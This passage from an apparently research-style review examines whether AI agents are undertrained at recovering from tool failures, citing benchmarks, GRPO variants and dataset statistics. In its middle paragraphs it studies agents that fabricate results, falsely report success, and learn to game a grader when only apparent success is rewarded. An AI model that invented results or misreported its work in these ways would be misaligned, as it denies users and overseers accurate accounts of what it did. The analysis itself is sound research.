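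PALADIN's list of actions and *Bench2Robust*'s tool memory are weaker evidence for this explanation because they supplied information as well as a reminder. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) was stricter, comparing recovery advice with a neutral reminder. In the three main comparisons, advice changed success by −8.3, 0.0 and +1.1 points, although missing results make the last two inconclusive. A revised version helped GPT-4o mini. Sol and Claude already completed the cases where recovery was possible, so more recovery training could hardly have improved their scores there.

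Prompting works less well for implicit faults. In Kraishan's study, telling agents to check every result didn't help them notice wrong values. *Bench2Robust*'s tool memory raised success by 18 to 25 points after timeouts, rate limits, server errors and garbled responses, and training then added only 1 to 7. For false values, the memory lowered success by 4.6 points and training added 10.5. These results suggest that agents mainly need guidance for familiar errors and practice for recognising bad data, though the training results come from one model.

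Rewarding apparent success could make an agent worse at honest recovery. Suppose an agent attempts an impossible task eight times, and honest reports earn no reward. It reports the problem seven times and once invents an answer that the grader accepts. GRPO gives the invented answer an advantage of +2.6 and each honest report −0.4, so training makes invention more likely. *Bench2Robust* gave no reward for stopping correctly on its impossible tasks, and cautions that it can't show the model learned to stop.

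*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that agents sometimes invented results even when they could see the error message, so failing to notice the error can't explain those cases. Agents' over-persistence after clear evidence is also consistent with this. But training on successful runs doesn't seem to be the cause. In PALADIN's tests, false claims of success fell from 71% to 32% of failures after Gemma was trained on successful runs alone. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model and reward only one for honest reports.

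When a fault forces an agent to find another route, the task becomes harder, which explains part of the lost accuracy. In *Hell or High Water*, Qwen 2.5 lost very little accuracy when it didn't have to search for the alternative functions. Researchers could check this elsewhere by removing the broken tool before the run starts. If the agent still fails as often, the other route is hard, but if it does much better, the difficulty lies in responding to the failure.

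These explanations can overlap. Tsui's models could already correct themselves, since one word was enough to prompt it, but training on a few thousand examples also made them do it unprompted. Arguably, they needed more training in when to correct themselves rather than in how to do it.

### Undertrained compared with what?

Most skills improve with focused practice, so a gain from recovery training doesn't prove that recovery had received less training than other skills. If 1,000 extra recovery examples raise recovery scores by six points, and 1,000 extra examples of ordinary work raise scores on ordinary work by just as much, developers haven't neglected recovery in particular.

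Fission-GRPO comes closest to making this comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO after equal numbers of training updates. After 312 updates, accuracy was 43.75% with ordinary GRPO and 46.12% with Fission-GRPO. After 432, the figures were 41.75% and 46.75%. Training on failed attempts still helped after further ordinary training had stopped helping. This supports the undertraining claim for a small model trained on only 630 examples, although Fission-GRPO also had the informative error messages.

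Whether the same is true of leading agents depends largely on training data that their developers don't publish. Some open datasets give an indication. In each training example, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "However".

| Dataset | Median per example | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0 | 1 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 mixture for OLMo 2 | 0 | 1 |
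| Mixture-of-Thoughts (reasoning) | 30 | 202 |
| OpenThoughts3 (reasoning) | 170 | 278 |

The reasoning datasets contain a lot of self-correction, while the ordinary datasets contain almost none. Many current agents use reasoning models, so evidence from older models probably understates how much practice today's agents have had at correcting themselves. But an example can contain 170 words that signal self-correction and no failed tool calls, so these counts don't measure practice with tool faults.

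Companies are also working on the problem. Amazon researchers wrote *Bench2Robust*, and researchers at the Chinese companies Meituan and Xiaohongshu contributed to *Learning to Act under Noise* and Fission-GRPO. The papers don't show how much of this training goes into the companies' products. To compare recovery with other skills, outsiders would need to know how many training runs included a tool fault, how many of those the agent recovered from, and whether an honest report of failure earned any reward.
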